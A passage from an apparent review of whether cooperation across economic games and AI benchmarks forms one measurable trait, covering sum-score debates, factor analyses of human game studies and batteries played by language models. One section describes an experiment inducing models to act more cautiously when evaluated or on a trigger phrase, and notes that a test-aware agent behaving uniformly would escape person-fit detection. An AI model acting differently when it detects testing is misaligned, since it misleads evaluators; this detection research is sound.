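The third battery has the highest alpha, but only half of the variance in its total comes from what all ten games share. The 0.50 also depends on the assumption that the general factor affects both sets equally. The correlations can't confirm this with only two sets of games, so a battery needs at least three kinds of game to separate a general factor from the group factors.

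Omega-hierarchical also doesn't show what the general factor is. In the earlier example, where understanding the rules mattered as much as cooperativeness, it would be 0.82, because understanding affects every game and so counts as part of the general factor. A high value supports the claim that the games share one thing, but other evidence is needed to show that this thing is cooperativeness.

### The dispute over sum scores

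Psychologists disagree about how similar the loadings have to be. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up items amounts to adopting a factor model with equal loadings and equal error variances, and that this needs the same justification as any other model. Their argument also applies to averages, since an average is the sum divided by the number of items.

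They demonstrate this with a classic data set in which 301 people took six short ability tests. Scores from the model with equal loadings matched the plain sums perfectly (R² = 1.00). When they let each test have its own loading, the estimated loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, and the resulting scores shared only 76 per cent of their variance with the sums. Two people with the same sum could now have different scores, depending on which tests they did well on. The estimated reliability also changed, from 0.72 using alpha to 0.87 using a coefficient designed for weighted scores.

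The low loadings in this example could mean that the battery measures two abilities, rather than one ability that some tests measure less well. Three of the tests concern language (understanding paragraphs, completing sentences and defining words), while the others involve adding, counting dots and telling curved letters from straight ones. If the battery does measure two abilities, weighting the tests differently would not fix the score.

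In *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, Widaman and Revelle (2024) defended an earlier reply in which they had rejected McNeish and Wolf's main claim. They had argued in that reply that a sum does not require equal loadings, only that one factor underlies the items. If the loadings differ, researchers should measure reliability with a version of omega instead of alpha, but the sum remains a reasonable estimate of the trait. They added that sums are easier to compare between studies because the calculation is always the same, whereas a factor analysis produces new weights for each sample.

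For a battery of games, Widaman and Revelle make the stronger argument about weights. The studies of language models described so far cover a few dozen models at most, and loadings estimated from so few would change considerably if the researcher replaced some of them. Equal weights don't depend on which models took part. Both sides agree on the most important point here, that a researcher has to examine the structure of the items before adding them up. According to a review that McNeish and Wolf cite, only 13 per cent of 301 studies presented any evidence about that structure.

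The choice of method may also matter less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom observe that different ways of building a test often give similar results. When they don't, the cause may be that nobody has spelled out a theory of the attribute, which leads to noisy data. Cooperativeness seems likely to have this problem, because many motives can lead to the same move.

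McNeish and Wolf concede in a footnote that a sum might look more like a formative variable than a reflective one, but they say the two often lead to the same results in practice. The numbers may be the same, but the choice of model still affects what a researcher may do with them, such as whether a game can be dropped.

### Every computed score is a composite

Beauducel and his co-authors go further and argue that any individual score computed from reflective indicators is itself formative. In a one-trait model of ten games, each agent has eleven unknown quantities (its level of the trait and ten errors) but only ten results, so no formula can recover the trait exactly. The researcher can only take a weighted combination of the results, which has the form of a formative equation without a disturbance term, whether the weights are equal or come from a factor analysis. They conclude that critics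 of causal-formative indicators should make the same criticisms of factor scores and sums.

They call such scores causal-formative, though Bollen and Bauldry's term for these scores is composites. The argument is correct about how the score is calculated, but a score calculated this way can still estimate a trait. The average of the three thermometers is also a composite, and it estimates the room's temperature. So the formula alone cannot show which reading is right, and someone who reports a composite can defend it as an estimate of a trait if the five conditions hold.

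Beauducel and colleagues also propose testing the score itself by treating it as if it were the factor and checking how well it reproduces the observed correlations. They measure the typical discrepancy with the standardised root mean square residual, for which 0.08 or less usually counts as good. In their anxiety data, it was 0.067 for the factor model, 0.197 for the plain sum and 0.198 for the weighted factor score.

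This test is hard for a short battery to pass. By their formula, ten games that all correlate at 0.2 give a discrepancy of about 0.32, even when a single trait generates the correlations exactly. This is mainly because the test also counts how much of each game's own variance the score can reproduce, and when correlations are weak, most of that variance is error. A poor result therefore shows that the score is a noisy measure of the trait, not that the games lack a common trait. With 16 indicators, the correlations would have to reach about 0.80 to bring the discrepancy down to 0.06.

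### Audits of AI benchmark totals

Developers and journalists often rank AI models by their average over several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Three teams have examined such averages, with far more models than any study of games has used. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six capability benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

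Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked with item response theory, a family of reflective models for items that an agent either passes or fails. In their version, the probability that a model with trait level θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point, and it plays the part of a loading. They fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight trait estimates, and then looked for common factors among the eight, using the 134 models with complete data.

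A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, was 0.32, whereas values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. Three factors, which the team named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. The statistical criteria disagreed on whether the data support two factors or three. It is safe to conclude that there are at least two, so an average of the eight benchmarks does not estimate a single safety trait.

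Capability benchmarks come closer to having a general factor. Hardy and colleagues compared how well six structures fitted the correlations between items and predicted answers held back from the analysis. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Assumed structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
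| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

They chose the bifactor model because it did well on both measures. But when they randomly shuffled which item belonged to which benchmark, flexible models could still fit well, so good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark labels mean anything. They acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

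Hardy and colleagues prove that two models can have the same score on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities. This can happen if the bifactor model is right, because six benchmarks yield only six scores, while the bifactor model has seven factors, one general and six specific. If the general and specific factors have equal weight in every item, raising the general factor by one unit and lowering all six specific factors by one unit leaves every score unchanged. Adding the scores into one total hides even more differences. The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

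The team found that the choice between a total score and a general factor matters most for the top-ranked models. The leaderboard's ranking correlated at 0.86 with a ranking by the general factor, which the team estimated with adjustments for differences between the models' contributors. Yet only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent by the general factor.

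### Orientation and what a coherent score measures

The damage from a wrong orientation is clearest in three of the safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench score a model higher for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard scores it higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on either refusal benchmark tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, while the two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.89. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18.

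When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed only OR-Bench-Hard, the mean correlation rose to 0.78. By the formula above, alpha would rise from below zero to 0.91. The reversed composite was also easier to estimate from a small sample of items. With 25 items chosen to suit each model, the ranking correlated at 0.96 with the full-benchmark ranking, compared with 0.79 before the reversal. Across seven composites, those whose parts agreed in direction were almost always the ones that a few items could recover.

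But the reversed composite no longer measures safety in any sense that a user would want. It measures how strict a model is, because a model now scores higher for refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The original orientation followed a sensible value judgement (refuse what is harmful, answer what is harmless) but produced an incoherent average. Researchers could face the same choice with a battery of games. If generous agents turned out to refuse more low offers in the ultimatum game, counting refusals as cooperative would raise alpha, whether or not refusing is cooperative. A researcher who sets orientations by the correlations may therefore end up with a good measure of a trait other than the intended one.

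Desai and colleagues found the same opposition between refusal and over-refusal with different models and benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate traits predicted a model's answers better than one shared trait. Separate traits improved prediction more for pairs that combined refusal with over-refusal than for any other combination of concepts.

### Shared formats, unequal items and unusual agents

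Errors in these data are rarely unrelated. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and asked whether models ranked similarly on benchmarks with the same concept. Reasoning, comprehension and refusal each had benchmarks in more than one answer format, so for these concepts they could also compare formats. The formats were multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by another language model. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

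One multiple-choice refusal benchmark clustered with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text refusal benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues likewise found pairs of items that remained correlated after they had accounted for every factor in their best models.

Similar loadings are just as rare at the level of single items. Within each of eight safety benchmarks, the item discriminations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated varied roughly tenfold, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination. Unequal discrimination does limited harm to a total over hundreds of items, for the reasons Widaman and Revelle give, but it can do more harm to an average over ten games.

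The same team tested for agents that do not fit the measurement model. They told some language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all items, only on the type of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They then computed a person-fit statistic, which is low when an agent's passes and failures are improbable for its overall level, for instance when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90 per cent of the runs with caution on one type of harm and 97 per cent of those with a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35 per cent of the runs with caution on all items, because a model that shifts on everything looks like an ordinary model with a different trait level.

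This limitation would also apply to games. An agent that recognises tests and plays kindly in all of them would produce a perfectly regular pattern and a high score. The team caught most such cases by comparing a model's results with its own earlier ones. Researchers can do the same with games only if they have trustworthy earlier results.

### From benchmarks to games

The same arithmetic applies to games, and the finding about formats probably does too. Games differ in whether the agent picks one of two moves or names an amount, whether it sees a payoff table or a story, and whether it plays once or repeatedly. Scores on four variants of the prisoner's dilemma may correlate because the variants share instructions. To separate the effects of game and format, a researcher could present each game in several formats and check whether results agree across formats within a game, and across games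 within a format.

The general factor may be weaker for cooperativeness than for capabilities. Capability items have right answers, and in Hardy and colleagues' data the general factor rose steeply with model size. Cooperative moves are not right answers in this sense, so there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to make them more often. Cooperativeness is a disposition, like the tendencies that safety benchmarks are meant to measure, and Desai and colleagues found that these correlate much less consistently than capabilities do. However, they do not take weak correlations as proof that a benchmark is bad, and they cite the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate.

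Games also involve other players. Desai and colleagues left out every task with more than one turn, so their results don't cover tasks like repeated dilemmas. If the agents in a study play against each other, one agent's defection lowers its partner's cooperation in the next round, and errors become correlated across agents as well as across games. A fixed set of programmed opponents avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on which opponents the researcher picked.

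The most practical difference is the amount of data. A single benchmark contains hundreds of items, while a battery may yield only ten indicators. Playing one game a thousand times measures behaviour in that game more precisely but doesn't add an indicator. The number of agents matters as much. With 25 agents, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.55, which includes both 0 and 0.5, the values that distinguish the two-trait battery from the one-trait battery. With 134 agents, the interval narrows to 0.03 to 0.36. Both calculations treat the agents as independent, but Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models. A study that includes five versions of the same language model has fewer independent agents than it appears to have.

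## Experiments in which people played several games

Researchers have far more data on people playing games than on AI agents playing them, and they have used it to test whether people who cooperate in one game also cooperate in others. They generally do, but the correlation between any two decisions is weak, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

### The cooperative phenotype

The best-known claim that a single trait underlies cooperation across games comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They collected decisions from over 1,400 people, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where Americans do small paid tasks. Decisions in the cooperation games (the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles of the trust game) correlated with one another and formed one factor.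 Cooperative decisions made on average 124 days apart correlated about as strongly. Paying to punish people who had behaved badly and reluctance to compete were not part of the factor.

They describe the trait as "a substantial shared input" to each cooperative decision, which leaves room for influences specific to each game. They did not claim that the games are interchangeable.

Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Most were members of a representative Norwegian panel who answered an online survey in two waves about four months apart. In the first wave, they played a dictator game with 2,000 kroner and a public goods game. In the second, they played a one-round prisoner's dilemma and another dictator game, with 1,000 kroner and a threat of punishment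 for whoever kept the most in a random group of three.

| Norway | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game with punishment | Punishing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Public goods game | | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | | | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Dictator game with punishment | | | | 0.27 |

Each correlation is based on far fewer than 7,000 people, because most of the panel played only the first dictator game. The correlations among the cooperation games come from between 450 and 1,026 people, and those with punishment from between 95 and 241. The researchers also paid out only one dictator's decision from the whole sample, so each participant's gift had roughly a one in 5,000 chance of costing them anything.

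In the other three countries, participants played only a dictator game and a public goods game. The two correlated at 0.31 in the United States, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. With 582 Americans, 320 Austrians and 199 Swedes, the American correlation is significantly higher than either of the others (p is about 0.01 in both comparisons), although Reigstad and her co-authors call the three qualitatively similar. Nationality may not explain the difference, because the Americans were adults taking a web survey, while the Austrians and Swedes were students in a laboratory. Students may differ less from one another in cooperativeness, which would lower the correlations.

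The most persuasive evidence for a single trait is in the Norwegian table. Giving in the later dictator game correlated at 0.25 with giving in the first dictator game, four months earlier, and almost as strongly, at 0.24, with contributions in the public goods game. If people had stable habits that applied only to dictator games, the first correlation should be clearly higher. Taken alone, the three games fit a one-trait model with loadings of 0.48 for the first dictator game, 0.46 for the public goods game and 0.53 for the later dictator game, so the trait would account for between 21 and 28 per cent of the variance in each decision.

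The prisoner's dilemma fits less well. With four games, the tetrad comparison is possible. A single trait would make the three products of correlations equal, and they are 0.026, 0.011 and 0.033. By a rough calculation, the largest gap between them is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the data are consistent with a single trait but are not strong evidence for one. An equally weighted average of the four games would have an alpha of about 0.45, which is good enough for comparing large groups but poor for ranking individuals.

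The evidence that cooperativeness is stable over time is limited. Reigstad and colleagues grouped the Norwegians by their first-wave choices. In the second wave, those who had given nothing in either game cooperated at about 30 per cent, those who had given something at about 50 per cent, and those who had given everything at about 60 per cent. The groups stayed in the same order but were much closer together than in the first wave.

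The team also scored each person's stability as 1 minus the distance between their average choices in the two waves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and classed the 70.8 per cent who scored above 0.67 as highly stable. But someone who picked numbers at random, evenly across the scale, would qualify 55 per cent of the time. In a group where everyone gives about half, almost everyone would qualify, even if people's first choices did not predict their second.

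### Four components instead of one

Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016), in *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, used a much wider range of measures and found several dimensions. They gave 14 measures to 187 people and to a second sample of 142. These included a dictator game, a trust game, two punishment games, donations to real charities and three questionnaires. In another measure, the Zurich Prosocial Game, participants steered a figure through a maze towards treasure and could use up their own keys to unblock another player's path. The other players were simulated, but participants believed they were real.

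A principal component analysis of the first sample gave four components:

| Component | Main measures | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistically motivated | dictator giving, trust, helping in the maze, donations, hypothetical divisions of money | 15% |
| Norm motivated | punishing stinginess towards oneself or a third person, helping those who had helped | 13% |
| Strategically motivated | giving more under threat of punishment, helping less when it is costly | 11% |
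| Self-reported | questionnaires on helpfulness, empathy and (reversed) Machiavellian attitudes | 10% |

People's scores on the four components were uncorrelated, even though the analysis allowed the components to correlate. An overall prosociality score from this battery would therefore summarise four separate things.

Principal components are weighted sums, so this step alone could not reveal latent traits. The team then fitted a factor model with the same structure to the second sample. Its comparative fit index was 0.91, below the usual 0.95, but its RMSEA of 0.042 was good. A rival model that grouped the measures by method (economic games, computer tasks, questionnaires and hypothetical choices) fitted much worse, with a comparative fit index of 0.65. This counts against the idea that the components merely reflect task format. The self-report component is an exception because it contains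 only questionnaires, and Böckler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it reflects a real disposition or a shared method.

The four behavioural measures in the altruistic component (dictator giving, trust, helping and donating) were only weakly correlated. Their average correlation was 0.19 in the first sample, which is close to the Norwegian figures, and 0.10 in the second. The correlation between trust and donations fell from 0.28 to −0.01. Scores on the component also rose slightly with intelligence test results (0.17), so it may partly measure how easily people handle the tasks.

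The strategic component partly results from how the team scored the games. "Strategic giving" is the amount a person gives under threat of punishment minus the amount the same person gives as dictator. Subtracting the dictator gift nearly guarantees a negative correlation with it. If the two gifts have equal variances and correlate at r, the correlation between the difference and the dictator gift is

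−√((1 − r)/2)

which is −0.5 when r is 0.5. The observed figure was −0.51, and Böckler and colleagues acknowledge the artificial dependence. Working back from the published standard deviations, the raw gifts correlated at about +0.29 in the first sample and +0.47 in the second. A researcher who entered the raw gift under threat would have had another measure that went along with dictator giving. The same people making the same choices can thus support one dimension or two, depending on which quantity the researcher takes from a game.

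### A general benevolence dimension

Hubbard, Harbaugh and colleagues (2016) came to the opposite conclusion about self-reports in *A general benevolence dimension that links neural, psychological, economic, and life-span data*. They compared questionnaires, actual choices about giving to charity, and brain scans from adults of different ages. In the scans, they compared activity in the brain's reward areas when a charity received money with activity in the same areas when the participant did. They counted people as more purely altruistic if these areas responded relatively strongly to the charity's gain.

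All three kinds of evidence loaded on one higher-order factor, which the team called General Benevolence. In a higher-order model, each domain has its own factor, and the general factor explains why the domain factors correlate. Equally weighted totals showed the same pattern. Benevolence rose with age.

The agreement between measures as different as a questionnaire and a brain scan is notable because they share little method that could produce a correlation. But Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the study had only 80 participants and that Ulrich Mayr, one of the researchers, wanted larger studies to confirm the result. The top level of the model also can't be tested, because three domains, like three games, have just enough correlations to work out the loadings.

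The study supports a single dimension of willingness to benefit others, mainly through charity. It included no game in which players had to guess what a partner would do, so it cannot show that benevolence also governs cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Different motives in the same people

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) was designed to test a theory rather than to find a trait. The theory, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, is that people dislike having less than others (envy) and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more (guilt). If each person's levels of envy and guilt are fixed, they should predict that person's behaviour in every game.

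At Royal Holloway, 72 people played four games without learning any results in between, and the researchers analysed the 61 whose choices gave clear estimates. They measured envy by the lowest offer a person accepted in an ultimatum game, and guilt by how much money a person would give up to get an equal split in a modified dictator game. The other two games were a two-player public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds.

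The theory often predicted the group's overall behaviour well but predicted individual behaviour badly. It implied that the 30 people with low envy would cooperate as first movers in the dilemma. In total, 21 people cooperated, a difference small enough to be chance. But the 21 included only 10 of the 30 people with low envy, along with 11 of the 31 with high envy, so envy did not predict who cooperated. A cooperativeness score could likewise match a population's average behaviour while predicting its members' behaviour badly.

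Correlations among the six decisions ranged from −0.03 to 0.49. Most of the highest involved the second mover's response to cooperation, which correlated at 0.49 with ultimatum offers, 0.43 with the person's own first move, 0.41 with public goods contributions and 0.34 with the modified dictator game. The modified dictator game correlated at only 0.13 with public goods contributions. Blanco and colleagues conclude that different games bring out different motives, and that these motives correlate only weakly within a person.

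The correlations Blanco and her colleagues found hardly differ from those behind the cooperative phenotype. The 15 correlations average about 0.21, and the one between giving and public goods contributions, 0.13, equals the Austrian figure. With 61 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, while 0.08 was enough with the 605 Norwegians. Blanco and her colleagues also wanted a person's choices in one game to predict what that person would do in the next, whereas the phenotype only required behaviour in one game to be related to behaviour in another. Correlations of 0.2 show that kind of relationship but are too weak to meet Blanco and her colleagues' standard of prediction.

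Some of the correlations probably come from expectations rather than kindness. People tend to assume that others will act as they would, which psychologists call a consensus effect. Someone who would repay cooperation as second mover therefore expects others to do the same, which makes it worthwhile to cooperate as first mover. The two moves then correlate even if the first is purely self-interested.

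In *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?* (2013), Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues had the same people play two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a "faith game", with several months between any two games so that one would not affect the next. Behaviour was strongly consistent across the games, and so was the relation between what people did and what they expected others to do. The long intervals make this good evidence of lasting differences between people. It does not show that the differences are all of one kind, and Yamagishi and his co-authors attribute them to both general social preferences and how people perceive the games.

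If expectations about others matter, they should matter more in some games than in others. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* found that people who believed others to be prosocial sent more in a trust game and contributed more to a public good, but this belief did not significantly predict choices in two other games. However, most direct comparisons between the games were not significant, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

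### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to measure. Hubbard and colleagues measured benevolence in three ways and found a benevolence dimension. In nearly all their games, Peysakhovich and his co-authors asked people to hand over money for someone else's benefit. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* treats their cooperative factor and the altruistic component of Böckler and colleagues as one family of games. On that reading, the two studies agree about giving, and Böckler and colleagues found more dimensions because they included more behaviours.

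Punishment measures make the largest difference to the factor structure. In Böckler and colleagues' two samples, punishing someone for stinginess towards oneself correlated at 0.58 and 0.64 with punishing on a stranger's behalf, and neither correlated much with giving. A battery needs two such measures to produce a separate punishment factor, and any battery that has them will tend to produce one. In the Norwegian study, punishing cost nothing but was still unrelated to most of the cooperation measures. Its one sizeable correlation was with giving in the game where givers could be punished, perhaps because people who punish expect others to do so too. All of these measures concern punishment for stinginess, not unprovoked destruction of another person's earnings.

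A researcher who wants a single score must also decide whether to count punishment as cooperative or uncooperative. In Böckler's first sample, averaging the four altruistic behaviours gives an alpha of about 0.48. Adding the two punishment measures lowers alpha to about 0.32 if they count as cooperative and raises it to 0.52 if they count as uncooperative. In the second sample, the corresponding figures are 0.32, 0.34 and 0.37. Punishment raises alpha there either way because the two punishment measures correlate with each other. Neither sample can show whether punishing a stingy player is cooperative.

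The number of decisions also varies. The Norwegian prisoner's dilemma was a single yes-or-no choice, while in a Tokyo study, *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, each participant made nine choices in one of the two dilemmas, with three stakes and in three positions. A yes-or-no choice loses information about the underlying inclination. If that inclination is normally distributed, splitting it in the middle multiplies its correlations by about 0.80. This would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to 0.18, so it cannot fully explain the correlation of 0.05 between the Norwegian dilemma and dictator game.

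Single choices are also erratic, even when averages are stable. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, gave people two tasks with matching incentives and found that their average willingness to cooperate carried over from one task to the other. Yet 28 per cent of responses contradicted the preference the same person had shown in the other task.

### Correcting for unreliability

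A person who plays the same game twice often chooses differently. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance between people that is not such random error, and researchers often estimate it by the correlation between two attempts. Random errors in one game have nothing to do with errors in another, so they add to the variance of each measure without adding to the covariance. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the correlation between the error-free quantities:

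r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρₓρᵧ)

where ρₓ and ρᵧ (rho) are the two reliabilities. Dividing by the square root undoes the effect. Take the Norwegian correlation of 0.22 between the dictator game and the public goods game, and suppose that both have a reliability of 0.50. The square root of 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.50, and 0.22 / 0.50 gives a corrected correlation of 0.44.

Unfortunately the result depends almost entirely on the reliability, and the evidence on that is thin. Brocklebank (2011), in *Personality predicts social preferences*, reports that 67 people played 12 games twice, two weeks apart, and that their choices correlated at 0.84 over time. A single decision is probably less reliable than that if the figure describes choices pooled over the games. At the other end is the Norwegian 0.25 between two dictator games four months apart. This is likely to be too low for a reliability, because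 the second game had a smaller stake and a threat of punishment. If both games in the pair are equally reliable, the correction gives:

| Assumed reliability of each game | Corrected correlation | Variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 77% |

Giving and contributing are largely separate habits if the top row is right, and nearly the same habit if the bottom row is. In the Norwegian study, a public goods contribution predicted later giving about as well as earlier giving did, which is a reason to favour the bottom row. But the observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with all three rows, so a researcher arguing from a corrected correlation has to measure reliability in the same study.

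Repeating each game is better than correcting for unreliability afterwards. The earlier formula for alpha also gives the reliability of an average of several decisions, with the reliability of one decision in place of the average correlation between games. If one decision has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75. With these reliabilities, two games whose true correlation is 0.88 will correlate at 0.22 when each is scored from one decision and at 0.66 when each is scored from nine. One laboratory could therefore report a weak correlation and another a strong one even if their participants did not differ. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated from one decision to the next. Decisions made within a few minutes of each other are affected by the same mood and misunderstandings, so the real gain in reliability is smaller than the calculated one.

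Correcting for unreliability can also overstate the correlation between games. If people misread the instructions of two games on the same afternoon, their errors may be related across the games, which can make the observed correlation too high, and dividing by the reliability then inflates it further. The correction also doesn't remove stable influences unrelated to cooperativeness, such as a lasting habit of choosing the middle of any scale.

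### What a positive correlation leaves open

A reflective model with positive loadings requires positive correlations, and the studies mostly found them among games of giving, contributing and trusting. Brocklebank reports a single dimension underlying 12 games and six measures of expectations. These results are enough to justify a summary score such as the one in *Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference*, which standardised cooperative behaviour in five games and averaged it as "overall prosocial behavior". They don't establish that one trait produces the correlations, a question McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) asked directly in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*

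Correlations between games can suggest a common cause that doesn't exist. Suppose, in an invented example, that people have four unrelated motives: concern for others, trust in others, respect for norms and a taste for risk. Each of four games depends equally on three of these motives and leaves out a different one. Any two games share two motives, so every pair correlates at 0.67. All the tetrad differences are zero, and a single factor with loadings of 0.82 fits perfectly, even though no motive affects all four games and nothing in the players' minds corresponds to the factor.

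Only a change in the players themselves would show whether a single trait affects behaviour in all four games. Strengthening people's concern for others would change behaviour in three of the games but not the fourth, while an increase in a single shared trait would change it in all four.

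## Batteries of games played by language models

Researchers can run much larger batteries on language models than on people, because a model can play thousands of games without getting tired. Two batteries from 2026 tested 25 and 41 models. Both found large differences between models, but neither has shown that its games measure a single trait.

### Ten cooperation games and 25 models

Affonso's battery has 38 games in eight categories, including trust, bargaining and auctions. The models played 51,906 trials, most of them ten rounds long. The cooperation rate covers ten games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a commons game, a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The rate ranges from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

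Models from the same developer sometimes cooperate at very similar rates. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But rates also change sharply between generations. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will score.

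In some of the ten games, a higher rate doesn't clearly mean more cooperative behaviour. The harshest prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 0. Two players who took turns defecting would each average 3.5 points a round instead of 3, with a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. In the bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 per cent of the players go, so neither going nor staying at home is cooperative in itself.

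If one trait underlies the cooperation rate, models that cooperate more should also trust more. Affonso reports that they do, with trust scores ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. In his averages by developer, however, this relationship depends on whether Meta is included. Meta's only model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time but had a trust score of 0.59, slightly above Anthropic's average of 0.57. Average cooperation and average trust correlate at 0.09 across all seven developers and at 0.79 without Meta. Seven averages are too few to show whether LLaMA is an exception or evidence that cooperation and trust are separate tendencies.

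Bargaining seems to be separate from cooperation. In the Nash demand game, two players each ask for a share of 100 tokens. If their demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. When models played each other, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent regardless of how often they cooperated elsewhere. Affonso concludes that the two tendencies are independent.

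The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The four models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time never played other models, so they are missing from the comparison. Affonso also writes that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection with cooperation. It is also hard to tell whether a low demand should count as cooperative, because if both players ask for 35 tokens, the remaining 30 go to nobody.

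### Two components from 25 models

Affonso also ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained 24.8 per cent of the variance and the second 10.1 per cent. He considers this consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence.

The analysis used five features of play: how unpredictable a model's choices were, how consistent they were, how often it made its most common choice, what it did in the first round, and how its behaviour shifted at the end. For most of these, a higher score indicates neither more nor less cooperation. A model that always cooperates and one that always defects score the same on the first three. The first component may therefore separate steady players from changeable ones. Affonso describes it as "overall behavioural intensity", which is not the same as prosociality.

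If every game supplies all five features, the analysis also has far more features (190) than models (25). By a rough calculation, the largest component of 190 unrelated features would explain about 8 per cent of the variance by chance. The five features overlap, however. If they were copies of one another, there would be only 38 distinct features, and the chance figure would be about 13 per cent. The first component is well above both figures, so the features do have something in common, but the second component could be mostly noise.

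A better test would compute each model's rate in each of the ten cooperation games and check whether the rates correlate across models. Other researchers can do this because Affonso has published every decision. The margins of error would still be wide, because there are only 25 models and some are the same model with and without extended reasoning.

### Different opponents and the final round

Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the programmed strategies, and played each game only once against each strategy.

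If a model responds to its opponents' moves, its cooperation rate depends on how often they cooperate. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6 made 72 per cent of its decisions just after an opponent had cooperated, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5 per cent after defection would cooperate about 66 per cent of the time with Opus's mix of opponents' moves and 48 per cent with Haiku's, although its disposition is the same.

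Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 points more than its Haiku models, and Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with capability. But Haiku's responses to cooperation and defection imply that it would cooperate about 14 points more if it met the same mix of the two as Opus 4.6. Not all of this increase comes from the choice of opponents, because strategies like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a model that cooperates. Comparing all 25 models only on their games against programmed strategies would remove most of the problem. The opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since it almost never cooperated with anyone.

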